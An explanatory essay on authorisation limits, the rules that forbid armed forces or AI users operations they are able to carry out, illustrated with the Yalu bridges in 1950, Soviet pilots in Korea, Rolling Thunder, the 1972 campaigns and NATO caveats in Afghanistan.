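# Authorisation limits: how political, legal and contractual rules restrict the use of capabilities that armed forces and AI users already have

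## What is an authorisation limit?

An authorisation limit is a political, legal or contractual rule that forbids a party to carry out an operation for which it has the equipment, skill and access. Governments impose such limits on their own armed forces when they rule out certain targets, close certain airspace, or require a general to ask before using a certain weapon. Other limits come from outside the chain of command. A state that lends troops to a coalition may forbid them to fight outside one province, a state that sells missiles may forbid the buyer to fire them across a border, and an AI developer may forbid its customers to use its model for some kinds of work.

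The Korean War is a well-documented example. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by late October the US-led UN forces had driven the invaders back almost to the Yalu, the river that separates Korea from Manchuria in north-eastern China. American bombers could fly over Manchuria, but their orders forbade it. The ban remained in place after China entered the war that autumn. According to *Within Limits*, a US Air Force history, the Americans kept China off-limits to both conventional and nuclear bombing.

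### What a limit is not

An armed force may leave a target alone because it lacks the means to attack it, rather than because a rule forbids the attack. In November 1950 the chief of staff of the US Air Force, Hoyt Vandenberg, complained that his service was flying too few night attacks in Korea. George Stratemeyer, who commanded the US Far East Air Forces, copied his own reply into his diary, published as *The Three Wars of Lt. Gen. George E. Stratemeyer* (1999). He blamed fog, mountains and a shrinking area of operations, but above all missing equipment, which no change of orders would have supplied. He wrote that only four aircraft of the squadron sent out for the work had complete radar, and twelve were waiting for parts.

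Deterrence is harder to distinguish from a limit. A deterred party has the means to act and nobody forbids it, but it expects the opponent's response to do it more harm than the act would do good. Often superiors are deterred, and their subordinates are under a limit as a result. In the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, feared that an attack on Manchuria would bring in more Chinese troops and perhaps the Soviet Union. This fear deterred Washington. The bomber crews were under a limit because their superiors had turned the fear into an order. A practical test for a limit is whether one message from a higher authority would change what the party does. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, wanted to send aircraft over the border and was waiting for such a message.

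Commanders also choose to hold back in individual cases. In mid-November, after eleven days of maximum effort, the head of Stratemeyer's bomber force, General O'Donnell, returned his units to a normal rate of flying so that crews could rest and mechanics could repair the engines. He could have reversed that decision without asking anyone. An authorisation limit, by contrast, is set in advance for a whole class of operations, and the party under it has no power to waive it.

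### A simple model

Let *F* be the set of operations that a party can carry out now with its equipment, skill and access, and let *A* be the set that the rules permit. A party that obeys the rules carries out only operations in both sets, *F* ∩ *A*. It forgoes those in *F* but not in *A*, written *F* \ *A*, and breaches the limit if it carries out one of them. Some operations are in *A* but not in *F*, such as the radar-guided night attacks that Stratemeyer's crews were permitted to make but could not, because they had no radar sets. A rule can also forbid something the party cannot yet do, in which case it has no practical effect until the party acquires the means.

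An "operation" here includes the target, the route, the hour, the weapon and the unit. "Bomb the bridge" is therefore many operations, and a rule may remove some of them and leave the rest. This matters for the price of a limit. Let *v*(*x*) be the military worth of an operation *x*, with politics left aside. Then:

price of the limit = (highest *v* in *F*) − (highest *v* in *F* ∩ *A*)

An authorisation limit causes no loss if the best operation is permitted, however long the list of prohibitions. The loss is large if one prohibition removes the only good way to do the job. A party can incur a loss even on a target it is allowed to attack, if the rule prohibits the best approach. Whether the limit is worth the loss depends on the harm it averts, which *v* does not include.

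*F* and *A* also change independently. In November 1950 US Navy aircraft had orders to bomb bridges just below the Suiho dam on the Yalu but to leave the dam's power plant alone, so the plant was within reach. From July 1951, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later raids, the UN commander could order attacks on any North Korean power plant except Suiho at his own discretion. In June 1952 the Joint Chiefs asked the State Department whether it objected to adding Suiho to a planned attack. Authorising the addition would change *A* but not *F*, which had included the plant for a year and a half.

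By convention, *F* includes what the party could do if a lock that exists only to enforce a rule were open. For example, it includes the use of a bomb that will not arm without a code, even though the crew cannot, in a sense, use that bomb. Excluding such uses would remove the most firmly enforced limits from the model.

### Who sets a limit, what it bounds, what makes it hold

Authorisation limits come from several sources. A government usually limits its own armed forces through rules of engagement, the orders that tell them when, where, against whom and how they may use force. A legislature can forbid an operation by statute or refuse to fund it. An ally that contributes troops to a multinational force can attach a national caveat, which restricts how the coalition's commander may use those troops. A supplier can attach an end-use restriction to a sale or gift, which limits what the recipient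 may do with the weapon or service. An AI developer can similarly restrict its users through a usage policy, the contractual terms that list the uses it forbids. Several of these sources can restrict one party at the same time, and an operation then needs permission from all of them.

Authorisation limits also differ in what they restrict, which may be the target, place, time, method, purpose or user. The orders in force in Korea in the autumn of 1950 covered all six. MacArthur spared the power plants, a limit on targets, and kept his pilots out of Manchuria, a limit on place. An order of early November stopped bombing near the border until further notice, a limit on time. The Navy Department Library's *On to the Border*, a chapter of the US Navy's history of the war, describes a limit on method, a prohibition on fire-bombing inhabited areas from the start of the conflict until 5 November.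 The Joint Chiefs tied their permission for one set of attacks to a purpose, the safety of MacArthur's forces. Under their September instructions, only Korean ground troops were to operate in the region along the border, a limit on the user.

Finally, a limit needs a means of enforcement. Armies rely mostly on orders and punishment for disobedience. Some weapons and operations also need approval from a release authority, the person or office that must consent before use. Between companies, or between states and companies, limits are often enforced by contract, and a customer who breaks the contract may lose the service or face a claim for damages. A technical lock is a device or software measure that makes the forbidden use difficult or impossible. Dependence on the supplier can also enforce a limit without any lock, because a buyer that will need spare parts and ammunition next year has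 reason to respect conditions it could physically ignore today.

### The Yalu bridges, November 1950

By early November 1950, Chinese troops and supplies were moving into Korea over the Yalu bridges. The most important pair joined the Korean town of Sinuiju to Antung in Manchuria. On 5 November, MacArthur ordered Stratemeyer to destroy every bridge between Korea and Manchuria.

His order covered only the Korean end of each bridge, which Stratemeyer took to mean the first span over water from the Korean shore, and it allowed attacks near the river only when crews could see their targets. It followed the Joint Chiefs' September instruction that UN forces were under no circumstances to cross the Manchurian or Soviet frontier. The bombers were therefore already limited to half of each bridge before the argument of the following days.

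Washington then stopped the attack altogether. Early on 7 November, Tokyo time, a few hours before the bombers were due to leave, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border. The United States had promised to consult Britain before taking any action that might affect Manchuria, and its diplomats were trying to get the UN Security Council to take up the Chinese intervention. Stratemeyer read the order narrowly. He forbade bombing in the strip but still let his fighter pilots attack there with napalm, rockets and machine guns. MacArthur complied under protest. He told the Joint Chiefs that more Americans would die with every hour of delay and asked them to put the matter before the president.

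The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) replied that they agreed cutting the bridges would make MacArthur's forces safer, unless it provoked a larger Chinese effort or a Soviet one. They let him bomb targets near the frontier, including the "Korean end of Yalu bridges", if he still thought it essential to the safety of his troops. He still could not bomb dams or power plants on the river, and his airmen had to take extreme care to stay out of Manchurian airspace. The suspension lasted less than a day and delayed the Sinuiju raid from 7 to 8 November, and it affected the campaign far less than the ban on crossing the border did.

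A pilot who may not pass the middle of a river has to attack a bridge by flying along the river, across the bridge's width. At Sinuiju, according to TIME's *Some Crazy War*, B-29 heavy bombers made ten-minute runs just inside a line down the centre of a river 2,500 feet wide. Each B-29 released its bombs in a row. On 13 November the crews set them to fall 50 feet apart, so at most one bomb from each row could hit a deck narrower than that when the aircraft crossed it at a right angle. A run along the length of the bridge would have put much of the row on the deck, but it would have taken the bomber over Manchuria.

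Navy dive bombers had a related difficulty. Their bombs normally scattered more along the line of flight than to either side and, according to the Navy Department Library, any error in range on this approach meant a miss. The bends of the Yalu made aiming harder for the B-29s, which needed a long straight run and could not fly straight across the bends.

The fixed approach also helped the defenders because guns on the Manchurian bank could fire at aircraft on a predictable route. The Americans could neither attack those guns nor follow the Soviet-built MiG-15 jets back across the river. On 14 November, after some fifteen MiGs had attacked the B-29s, two bombers came down in Korea with battle damage. Three more had to land because of engine failures, which Stratemeyer blamed on the bombing altitude of 25,000 feet. He told MacArthur that he opposed sending bombers against the bridges without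 proper fighter cover, even if the escorts had to violate the border. MacArthur agreed but had no authority to allow border violations. He said that if the air force could not reach a bridge without one, it should wreck the roads and railways leading from the bridge into Korea. In the model's terms, he chose the next best operation in *F* ∩ *A*.

One bomb seems to have landed across the border anyway. In the raid of 13 November, nine B-29s dropped 102 bombs, and the main pattern fell within 1,400 feet of its centre. One explosion occurred 4,123 feet away, on the Antung side. If the bomb was American, the breach was unintended. The commanders disagreed about whether to admit it. Stratemeyer had already informed Vandenberg and thought a damaged fin was the likely cause. MacArthur told Stratemeyer that he admitted nothing and would make no report, and a second message to Vandenberg said the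 facts were too indefinite for a conclusion.

The bombing achieved little against the bridges. On 8 November, 79 B-29s attacked Sinuiju, accompanied by about 300 fighters according to TIME's *Busiest Week*. Seventy bombers carried incendiaries for the town and nine attacked the bridges. O'Donnell's first reports were glowing. The editor of Stratemeyer's diary cites Futrell's official history, *The United States Air Force in Korea*, for the later assessment that fire had destroyed about 60 percent of the built-up area and that the bridges were damaged at the approaches but still standing and usable.

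Carrier aircraft joined in the next day, and the Navy soon had orders to destroy the seven major bridges between Sinuiju and Hyesanjin, near the head of the river. According to the Navy Department Library, by the end of the month Navy pilots had brought down the Sinuiju highway bridge and destroyed spans at Hyesanjin, and B-29s had broken "one or two more", so three or four bridges were cut at some point. The Chinese and North Koreans improvised repairs, and the bridges were becoming unnecessary as the river froze. According to a press report of the first raid, preserved in Papers Past, the Yalu normally froze hard enough for military traffic in early December. In 1950 the ice was already nearly that thick in late November.

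It is uncertain how much of the failure the limit caused, because nobody flew the forbidden approaches for comparison. The bombing geometry and the lack of escorts suggest that the limit did make the bombing less effective. But repair gangs and ice would have hindered an unrestricted campaign too, and the campaign started late. By 31 October, according to Korean War Online's *Korean Service*, American intelligence had identified elements of five Chinese divisions south of the Yalu. MacArthur's headquarters estimated on 3 November that 12,000 Chinese troops were in North Korea; the editor of Stratemeyer's diary puts the true figure at about 300,000. If every bridge had fallen on 8 November, an army of that size would have been harder to supply, but it would already have been in Korea.

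## Why do governments forbid their own forces to strike targets they can reach?

Governments forbid such strikes mainly because they fear how the enemy or its allies would respond. In the Korean War, the United States barred its forces from crossing the Yalu, and the communist side similarly left the port of Pusan and American bases in Japan alone. No treaty required either side to hold back. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied game theory to war, gave the best-known explanation of how enemies come to observe such limits without discussing them.

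### Boundaries that nobody negotiates

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) began with puzzles in which people had to coordinate without speaking. In one, two commanders each send troops to hold a line on a map. Both want as much land as possible, but neither wants a fight. The troops clash if the lines overlap or leave a wide gap between them. Fourteen of the 22 people who played one commander and 14 of the 23 who played the other drew their line along the map's river. A random pair of players would therefore both have chosen the river about 39 percent of the time (14/22 × 14/23). Among players who chose some other line, only one of 56 possible pairings matched. The sample was small and informal, but the difference is large.

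Both players could settle on the river because the map had only one. It had several roads, so a player who picked a road could not expect the other to pick the same one. Schelling called such a conspicuous choice a focal point. A focal point may favour one side, but the other may still accept it because no other choice is as obvious to both.

Enemies in wartime can seldom negotiate the details of how they will fight. Schelling concluded that a limit reached without negotiation has to differ from its alternatives in kind rather than in degree. Germany and its Western enemies kept poison gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, and the rule "no gas" was unambiguous. A rule that allowed gas only to defenders, or only against soldiers, would have raised many questions about particular cases. The limits in the Korean War were equally clear. The Yalu was both a river and a national border,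 and nuclear weapons were easy to distinguish from conventional ones.

A side in a war that crosses such a limit may gain an advantage, but it also destroys the only limit both sides had recognised. Schelling argued that neither side could then be sure of finding a new one in time to stop the war from spreading. A government might therefore accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the limit.

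Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), distinguishes two reasons for responding when the other side enlarges a war. A government may need to act to avoid defeat, or it may want to punish the breach and discourage another. Schelling thought China entered the Korean War for the first reason, to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea. He saw no sudden change in American conduct that had provoked it. If he was right, an army can bring in a new enemy by winning, even if it respects every limit on targets.

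The choice can be written as a comparison. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a wider war while the limit stands, *p*₁ the chance if the forces cross it, and *L* the loss from a wider war, on the same scale as the price of the limit. The limit is worth keeping if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > price of the limit

If a wider war would be a hundred times as bad as the military disadvantage of sparing the targets, the limit is justified when striking them would raise the probability of that war by more than one percentage point. Schelling's theory does not provide these probabilities. He said that it helps in guessing where the limits of a war will form, but cannot be used to determine how likely they are to hold.

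### Soviet pilots in Korea

From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 fighters against the Americans from bases in Manchuria. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), Stalin feared American strategic bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. He therefore promised China only limited air support and tried to keep it secret. The aircraft carried North Korean markings, and the pilots wore North Korean uniforms. They had orders to speak Korean on the radio, but few of them understood it, so they carried lists of common phrases spelled out in Russian letters. Speaking from a list was hopeless in a dogfight, and the rules on disguise gradually lapsed.

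The limits on where Soviet pilots could fly lasted longer, because a captured pilot would have proved Soviet involvement. Pilots had to stay over communist-held territory and could not fly over the Yellow Sea. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected from his damaged aircraft over UN-held ground and shot himself to avoid capture.

Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953) describes the area in which this Soviet formation operated. At first the Yalu and the coast bounded the area. When the communist armies moved south, the corps also had to protect North Korean installations and supply routes to a depth of 75 kilometres. Within these limits, it flew more than 60,000 sorties (one sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and lost 319 aircraft and 110 pilots.

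National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley* notes that the MiG-15's range, as well as orders, kept it from going much farther south. The ban on flying over the sea is a clearer example of an authorisation limit, because the MiG-15 could reach the water off north-western Korea. American intelligence knew at the time that Soviet pilots were flying, but the disguise probably made it easier for both governments to avoid a public confrontation that neither wanted.

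### The rules for Rolling Thunder

By 1965 the United States was defending South Vietnam against an insurgency that North Vietnam directed and supplied. Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of the North, ran from 2 March 1965 to 31 October 1968. Cox (2018), in *H-Gram 017, Attachment 2*, a US Navy history, writes that the bombing was meant to press the government in Hanoi into concessions without killing too many civilians, destroying the North Vietnamese regime or drawing the Soviet Union or China into the war.

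In August 1964, the Joint Chiefs of Staff compiled a list of 94 targets, including airfields, bridges, railway yards, fuel depots, barracks and factories. General Curtis LeMay, then the Air Force chief of staff, wanted to attack them all in about sixteen days. Several civilian officials preferred a "slow squeeze", bombing minor targets first and moving in steps towards important ones. According to Perlego's *Operation Rolling Thunder*, both groups were considering the same assets and neither set out to harm civilians. The airmen wanted to destroy these assets, while the advocates of the squeeze wanted to threaten them.

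A government may spare a target because threatening to destroy it is more useful than destroying it. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* presents the bombing of North Vietnam as a new kind of limited war, which aimed to make the enemy expect losses greater than the war was worth. Such coercion requires the attacker to keep "an impressive unspent capacity for damage". It also differs from the mutual restraint of the Korean War, because North Vietnam could not bomb the United States in return. Historians disagree about how far Schelling influenced the campaign. An essay on History News Network claims that President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted his ideas in early 1964, while Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* cautions that such influence is hard to prove.

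Johnson adopted the gradual approach. The military-history writer Welsh recounts that in February 1965 the Joint Chiefs and McNamara sent Johnson a proposal for eight weeks of bombing. The campaign that followed lasted three years and eight months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005) describes a first raid on two minor targets just north of the zone that divided the two Vietnams. Officials in Washington had chosen the targets and the time of attack.

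Johnson kept the authority to approve strikes in the northern half of the country to himself. An article on the site Weapons and Warfare quotes his boast about the airmen: "They can't bomb an outhouse without my permission." Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, sent requests to the Joint Chiefs, who passed them to civilian officials in the Defense and State Departments. Johnson often made the final choice at a Tuesday lunch with McNamara, the secretary of state and a few advisers. No military officer attended these lunches regularly until late 1967.

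In 1965, according to Perlego, the rules of engagement barred air strikes within 30 nautical miles of the centre of Hanoi and within 10 of the centre of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The Hanoi circle covered about 9,700 square kilometres, or 6 percent of the country. Later rules divided each circle into an inner prohibited zone, where a strike needed a specific order from Washington, and an outer restricted zone, where crews could attack only targets that Washington had approved. The prohibited zones had radii of 10 nautical miles at Hanoi and 4 at Haiphong. A buffer zone along the Chinese border was 30 nautical miles deep in the west and 25 in the east. A jet flying at 480 knots crosses 30 nautical miles in less than four minutes, so the buffer left little room for a navigation error.

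The circles around the cities were poor boundaries by Schelling's standard. The Chinese border is on every map, but nothing on the ground marks a point 30 nautical miles from Hanoi, and Washington kept the distances secret. The North Vietnamese could roughly work out the protected areas by watching where bombs fell. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* records that they concentrated their anti-aircraft missiles around Hanoi and Haiphong.

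The United States at first barred its aircraft from attacking North Vietnam's SA-2s, Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles. In April 1965 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed an SA-2 site under construction near Hanoi, and commanders asked to bomb it before it was ready. Washington refused, partly because an attack might kill Soviet technicians. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in South Vietnam, recalled in his memoir *A Soldier Reports* (1976) that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, had ridiculed the request. McNaughton thought that Moscow had sent the missiles to placate Hanoi and that nobody would fire them. On 24 July a missile shot down an Air Force F-4 Phantom. Three days later F-105 fighter-bombers attacked two suspected sites. The Air Force lost six of them, mostly to anti-aircraft guns. The North Vietnamese had put a dummy missile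 at one site and emptied the other.

The harm done by this ban is easy to overstate. The United States confirmed the loss of 206 aircraft to missiles in the entire war, compared with 922 lost to all enemy weapons during Rolling Thunder alone. Even if all 206 had been lost during Rolling Thunder, missiles would have caused less than a quarter of the total. But missiles also forced crews to fly low enough for guns to reach them, and the 206 does not include aircraft lost to guns as a result. Bombing the first sites would also have brought only a delay as long as another limit allowed Soviet ships to deliver more missiles to Haiphong.

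Washington relaxed most of the rules over the next two years and then stopped the bombing in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 1965 | First attack on missile sites |
| 29 June 1966 | First attack on the main fuel depots at Hanoi and Haiphong |
| 24 April 1967 | First attacks on MiG airfields |
| 9 August 1967 | Permission for 16 more targets, some within 10 nautical miles of Hanoi and some in the Chinese buffer zone |
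| 1 April 1968 | End of bombing in the northern part of the country |
| 31 October 1968 | Announcement of an end to all bombing of the North |

Other limits lasted the whole campaign. Johnson never allowed the Navy to mine Haiphong harbour. Fear of Chinese intervention also kept the heavy B-52 bombers to a very limited role over the North, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history *To Hanoi and Back*.

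The campaign was nonetheless very large. The United States flew some 306,000 attack sorties and lost 922 aircraft, about three for every thousand of those sorties. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, sorties of all kinds rose from 55,000 in 1965 to 148,000 in 1966, and aircraft losses rose from 171 to 318. The bombing had still not broken Hanoi's will to continue or seriously hindered the movement of its troops and supplies to the South.

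### Did the limits make the bombing fail?

In August 1967 Sharp told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted to close the port of Haiphong, which handled most of North Vietnam's imports, and bomb the important targets around Hanoi. The subcommittee's chairman, John Stennis, a Democrat from Mississippi, sympathised with the commanders. Sharp and other officers argued that gradual escalation had given the enemy time to disperse supplies and build defences. They also pointed out that the bombing tied down roughly half a million people on repair work, and that heavier bombing would probably tie down more.

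McNamara answered on 25 August. By then the Joint Chiefs had recommended 359 fixed targets, and Johnson had authorised attacks on 302 of them. McNamara did not think striking the other 57 could decide the war. He said that communist forces in the South needed only about 15 tons of non-food supplies a day from outside, and that a few trucks could carry five times that amount. The subcommittee sided with the commanders and blamed civilian officials for overruling them.

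Two later studies of the campaign came closer to McNamara's view. In *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), Mark Clodfelter, a historian and former Air Force officer, accepted that political limits had constrained the bombing. He distinguished the war's positive aims, such as an independent South Vietnam, from its negative aims, such as avoiding war with China, which restricted the use of force. But he also blamed the airmen. Their doctrine called for attacks on industry and transport, which made sense against an industrial state fighting a conventional war. The communist forces in the South were mostly waging a guerrilla war and seldom fought. Clodfelter estimated that in 1967 they needed 34 tons of supplies a day from outside the South, or about fourteen loads for a 2.5-ton truck. North Vietnam was importing thousands of tons a day.

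The political scientist Robert Pape argued more generally in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that bombing coerces a government when it shows its leaders that their military strategy will fail, and that hurting civilians or threatening to hurt them rarely works. A guerrilla army that needs few supplies gives bombers little to destroy. Pape therefore thought that neither a gradual nor a sudden campaign was likely to make Hanoi give up in 1965.

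The attacks on fuel depots in the summer of 1966 are the nearest thing to a test. The Joint Chiefs had long asked for them and expected them to hamper the movement of men and supplies. Within about a month, American aircraft had destroyed most of North Vietnam's large storage tanks. No serious fuel shortage followed, because the North Vietnamese had spread their reserves among small tanks and drums across the country. Sharp could reply that Washington's delay gave them time to do this, and that an attack in early 1965 would have hit the fuel while it was still in the large tanks. That is a fair objection, but the communist forces in the South needed little fuel in 1965, when they were smaller and had few vehicles.

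A sudden campaign might also have worked by frightening Hanoi's leaders, regardless of its effect on their supplies. The evidence on this is thin and mostly unfavourable. In 1965 the leaders refused to negotiate because they believed that talks would show a lack of resolve and could not yet give them what they wanted. Sixteen days of heavy bombing might have changed that judgement. The commanders had good evidence that the rules lost them aircraft and time, but much weaker evidence that the rules caused their defeat.

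### What the 1972 campaigns add

After 1968, American aircraft were allowed to attack North Vietnam's defences only in "protective reaction", when those defences fired on or otherwise threatened them. Sherwood, in *Nixon's Trident*, counts more than 1,000 such strikes in 1970 alone. In 1972 the Air Force relieved General John Lavelle for exceeding this permission. The broader ban on attacking the North ended that spring, when North Vietnam invaded the South with more than 100,000 regular troops and hundreds of tanks.

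President Richard Nixon responded with Operation Linebacker, which lasted from 9 May to 23 October, and also mined Haiphong. According to another article on Weapons and Warfare, he announced the mining on television on 8 May and gave ships 72 hours to leave before the mines became active. The American intelligence estimate *SNIE 10-12-65* (1965) had already examined a plan to mine the main ports from the air, also with enough warning for ships to leave. The Navy could have mined the ports in 1965, but it waited six and a half years for permission.

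The invasion failed, and supporters of heavier bombing saw this as proof that they had been right. Pape and Clodfelter pointed instead to how the enemy's way of fighting had changed. Its tanks and heavy artillery needed fuel and shells every day, so attacks on supply lines did far more damage than they could have done to guerrillas. South Vietnamese troops and American air strikes on the battlefield also did much to stop the advance. Technology had also changed. In May 1972 laser-guided bombs brought down a span of the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had withstood hundreds of sorties during Rolling Thunder. Commanders in 1965 would not have had these bombs even if they had been given complete freedom.

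Linebacker II, from 18 to 29 December 1972, came closest to what LeMay had wanted. B-52s flew 729 sorties, mostly against targets around Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnamese missiles shot down 15 of the bombers. North Vietnam counted 1,624 civilian dead. On 27 January 1973 the two sides signed a peace agreement close to a draft they had discussed in October. It allowed North Vietnamese troops to remain in the South. Heavy bombing may well have helped Nixon obtain that settlement, but Johnson had the much more ambitious aim of getting North Vietnam to stop fighting in the South altogether.

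### Would fewer limits have brought China in?

Johnson and his advisers remembered Korea. *Washington Deterred* describes how a poorly equipped Chinese army used surprise and night fighting in 1950 to force most American units in North Korea to flee. Shortly before that offensive, Washington had dismissed a Chinese warning sent through an Indian diplomat. In 1965 Washington and Beijing both took more care over their messages.

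*Informing the Enemy* (Hershberg and Chen, 2005) examines how China and the United States signalled their intentions to each other. On 2 April 1965 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, asked President Ayub Khan of Pakistan to carry a message to Washington, but President Johnson then postponed Ayub's visit. On 31 May the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, gave the message to the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, Donald Hopson, who had it passed on. Its four points were that China would not provoke a war with the United States, that it meant what it said, that it was prepared, and that the war would have no limits if American bombs fell on China. The United States used ambassadors' meetings in Warsaw to assure China that it did not intend to attack it.

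*Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that the two governments, both afraid of a war, reached a tacit understanding to limit their involvement. Their conduct fits this description. Between June 1965 and March 1968, China sent about 320,000 soldiers to North Vietnam in rotation, peaking at about 170,000 in 1967. They repaired railways, built defences and fired anti-aircraft guns at American aircraft, which freed North Vietnamese soldiers to go south. American intelligence detected the Chinese troops, and Allen Whiting, a former State Department specialist on China, later argued that China had made little effort to hide them because it wanted Washington to notice. But China kept its troops out of the war in the South, and in July 1965 it refused Hanoi's request for pilots.

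The United States also escalated within South Vietnam but did not invade the North. The number of Americans in the South rose during 1965 from 23,000 advisers to 184,000 troops, according to The National Interest's *America's Last 'Pivot' to Asia* (2015). American and Chinese forces thus fought each other for years while their governments tried to avoid a war. Chinese gunners fired at American aircraft over North Vietnam, much as Soviet pilots had fought Americans over the Yalu.

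The American limits on attacking China and invading North Vietnam had stronger reasons behind them than the limits at Haiphong and on the missile sites. China had warned in its message that an attack on China would start a war, and it had promised Hanoi troops if the Americans invaded the North. Schelling's account of 1950 also supports the limit on invasion, since an invasion could have faced China with the defeat of an ally on its border. Bombing at Haiphong or the missile sites threatened neither China's territory nor the survival of North Vietnam, although it did put Soviet citizens at risk.

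Some of those risks became real. In June 1967 American aircraft fired on the Soviet freighter *Turkestan* in the port of Cam Pha and killed a member of its crew. Moscow protested but took no military action. In August 1967 Chinese fighters shot down two US Navy aircraft that had strayed over southern China, and the war did not widen. These incidents suggest that a single mistake was unlikely to cause a disaster. But both governments could see that these were mistakes, and they would have interpreted a deliberate policy of attacking ships or crossing the border differently.

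Critics of the limits can also draw on Vietnamese accounts. An article on HistoryNet cites translated sources in which General Vo Nguyen Giap, the North Vietnamese commander, urged his subordinates not to provoke the Americans into even a limited ground war in the North. The article argues that Giap expected to fight such a war alone, because North Vietnam would not put its army under Chinese control, and that the United States missed an opportunity by not threatening to invade. But Giap's expectations are poor evidence of what China would have done. Chinese leaders would have made that decision, and they had sent their army into Korea in 1950 against heavy odds.

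Later events also do not show whether a sudden attack on all 94 targets in the spring of 1965 would have brought China into the war. China stayed out when Johnson opened parts of the buffer zone to attack in August 1967, but he had extended the bombing towards the border in small steps over two years, and the Cultural Revolution had thrown China into turmoil. It also stayed out when Nixon mined Haiphong in 1972, but by then Chinese and Soviet troops had fought each other on their common border, and Nixon had visited Beijing.

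China's statements at the time are also hard to use as evidence, because China was trying to influence Washington. *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War*, a CIA paper of June 1965, treated them this way. A government has reason to sound determined whether it means to fight or is bluffing. Western governments later faced the same uncertainty about Russian warnings over Ukraine. In the inequality above, historians can roughly estimate the military disadvantage of Johnson's limits from the aircraft lost and the targets spared. They have no comparable way to measure *p*₁, because Johnson did not cross the boundaries that China had marked most clearly.

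## What changed in Afghanistan when permissions changed?

Afghanistan offers better comparisons than Rolling Thunder, when no second air force was fighting the same enemy under different rules. From 2003 NATO led the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), a coalition whose members fought in one country under different national rules. The rules for air strikes also changed over time, with ISAF's commander tightening them in 2009 and the United States loosening its own in 2017. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rules, because countries with loose rules tended to serve in the more dangerous provinces, and each change in the strike rules came with changes in troop numbers and strategy.

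### How a caveat reaches the battlefield

A government that lends troops to a coalition keeps the right to refuse particular missions. *Comparing Caveats*, by Saideman and Auerswald, describes how this worked in ISAF. Each government told its contingent which kinds of operation it would accept, and one officer in each contingent held the nation's "red card". If ISAF proposed an operation outside the instructions, this officer told the coalition's commanders that his country would not take part. Some instructions let him decide, while others required him to call home, in which case ISAF had to wait or find other troops.

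Governments normally told NATO about their written caveats. NATO staff had listed such restrictions in spreadsheets since the Bosnian war of the 1990s and planned around them. Governments were less open about unwritten caveats, which a commander might discover only when a contingent refused an order. Some units also avoided operations they expected to cause trouble at home, which officers called a "soft caveat". This is not strictly an authorisation limit, because the unit could have changed its mind without anyone's permission.

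Germany's restrictions were the most notorious. German troops could leave the northern region only with the defence minister's permission, which he rarely gave. Germany had also added a remark to NATO's rules of engagement, prohibiting its troops from using lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent. They therefore could not fire at Taliban fighters who were retreating or moving to a new position.

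Auerswald and Saideman's *NATO at War*, an earlier version of the study, gives other examples. Several officers mentioned a country whose troops could not go out at night. A Canadian member of parliament who had stayed at a German base said it was Germany, but German officers and politicians denied this. An American officer said one ally refused to carry Afghans, even wounded soldiers, in its helicopters.

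At a summit in Riga in November 2006, the countries that had restricted their forces agreed that ISAF could use those forces anywhere in Afghanistan "in extremis". Nobody defined the phrase, so commanders still could not include these troops in a plan for the south.

### Which governments imposed caveats

Saideman and Auerswald studied the years 2003 to 2009. They drew on about 85 interviews with officials and officers, examined Canada, France and Germany in detail, and coded the caveats of all 16 countries with at least 500 troops in Afghanistan. The coding depended mostly on where the troops could go and whether they could attack. At the end of 2009 it looked like this:

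| Type of government | Tight | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark |
| Presidential, single-party or minority | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France, Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

They explain the pattern by how coalition governments make decisions. The party least keen on a deployment can demand conditions for its consent, and removing a condition later requires all the parties to agree again. A president or the leader of a single-party government can set the rules alone, so the rules depend on that person's views.

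Seven of the eight coalition governments had tight or medium caveats, compared with three of the other eight. If the type of government made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 6 percent of the time. Turkey's classification as a coalition is doubtful, since a single party had governed it from 2002, before the period of the study. Moving Turkey to the other group raises that probability to about 12 percent. Political institutions probably matter, but 16 countries are too few to say how much.

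Denmark had loose rules despite its coalition government. Canada was also an awkward case, because a minority government that needs opposition votes would be expected to behave like a coalition. Its opposition parties were too divided to impose restrictions, so the head of the armed forces decided what limits to set. Until 2005 this was General Ray Henault, who was cautious because of a scandal in Somalia, where Canadian soldiers had beaten a prisoner to death. His commanders in Kabul had to ask Ottawa before any unusually risky operation, and an answer could take 24 hours or more.

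Henault's successor, Rick Hillier, had led ISAF in 2004, when he needed a Canadian colonel's consent to use Canadian troops and often failed to get it. He nicknamed the troops "CAN'T BATs", after CANBAT, NATO's abbreviation for a Canadian battalion. After he took over from Henault, commanders in the field could act first and explain afterwards. David Fraser, who led Canadian troops in heavy fighting in 2006, said he notified his superiors of operations and never had to seek approval.

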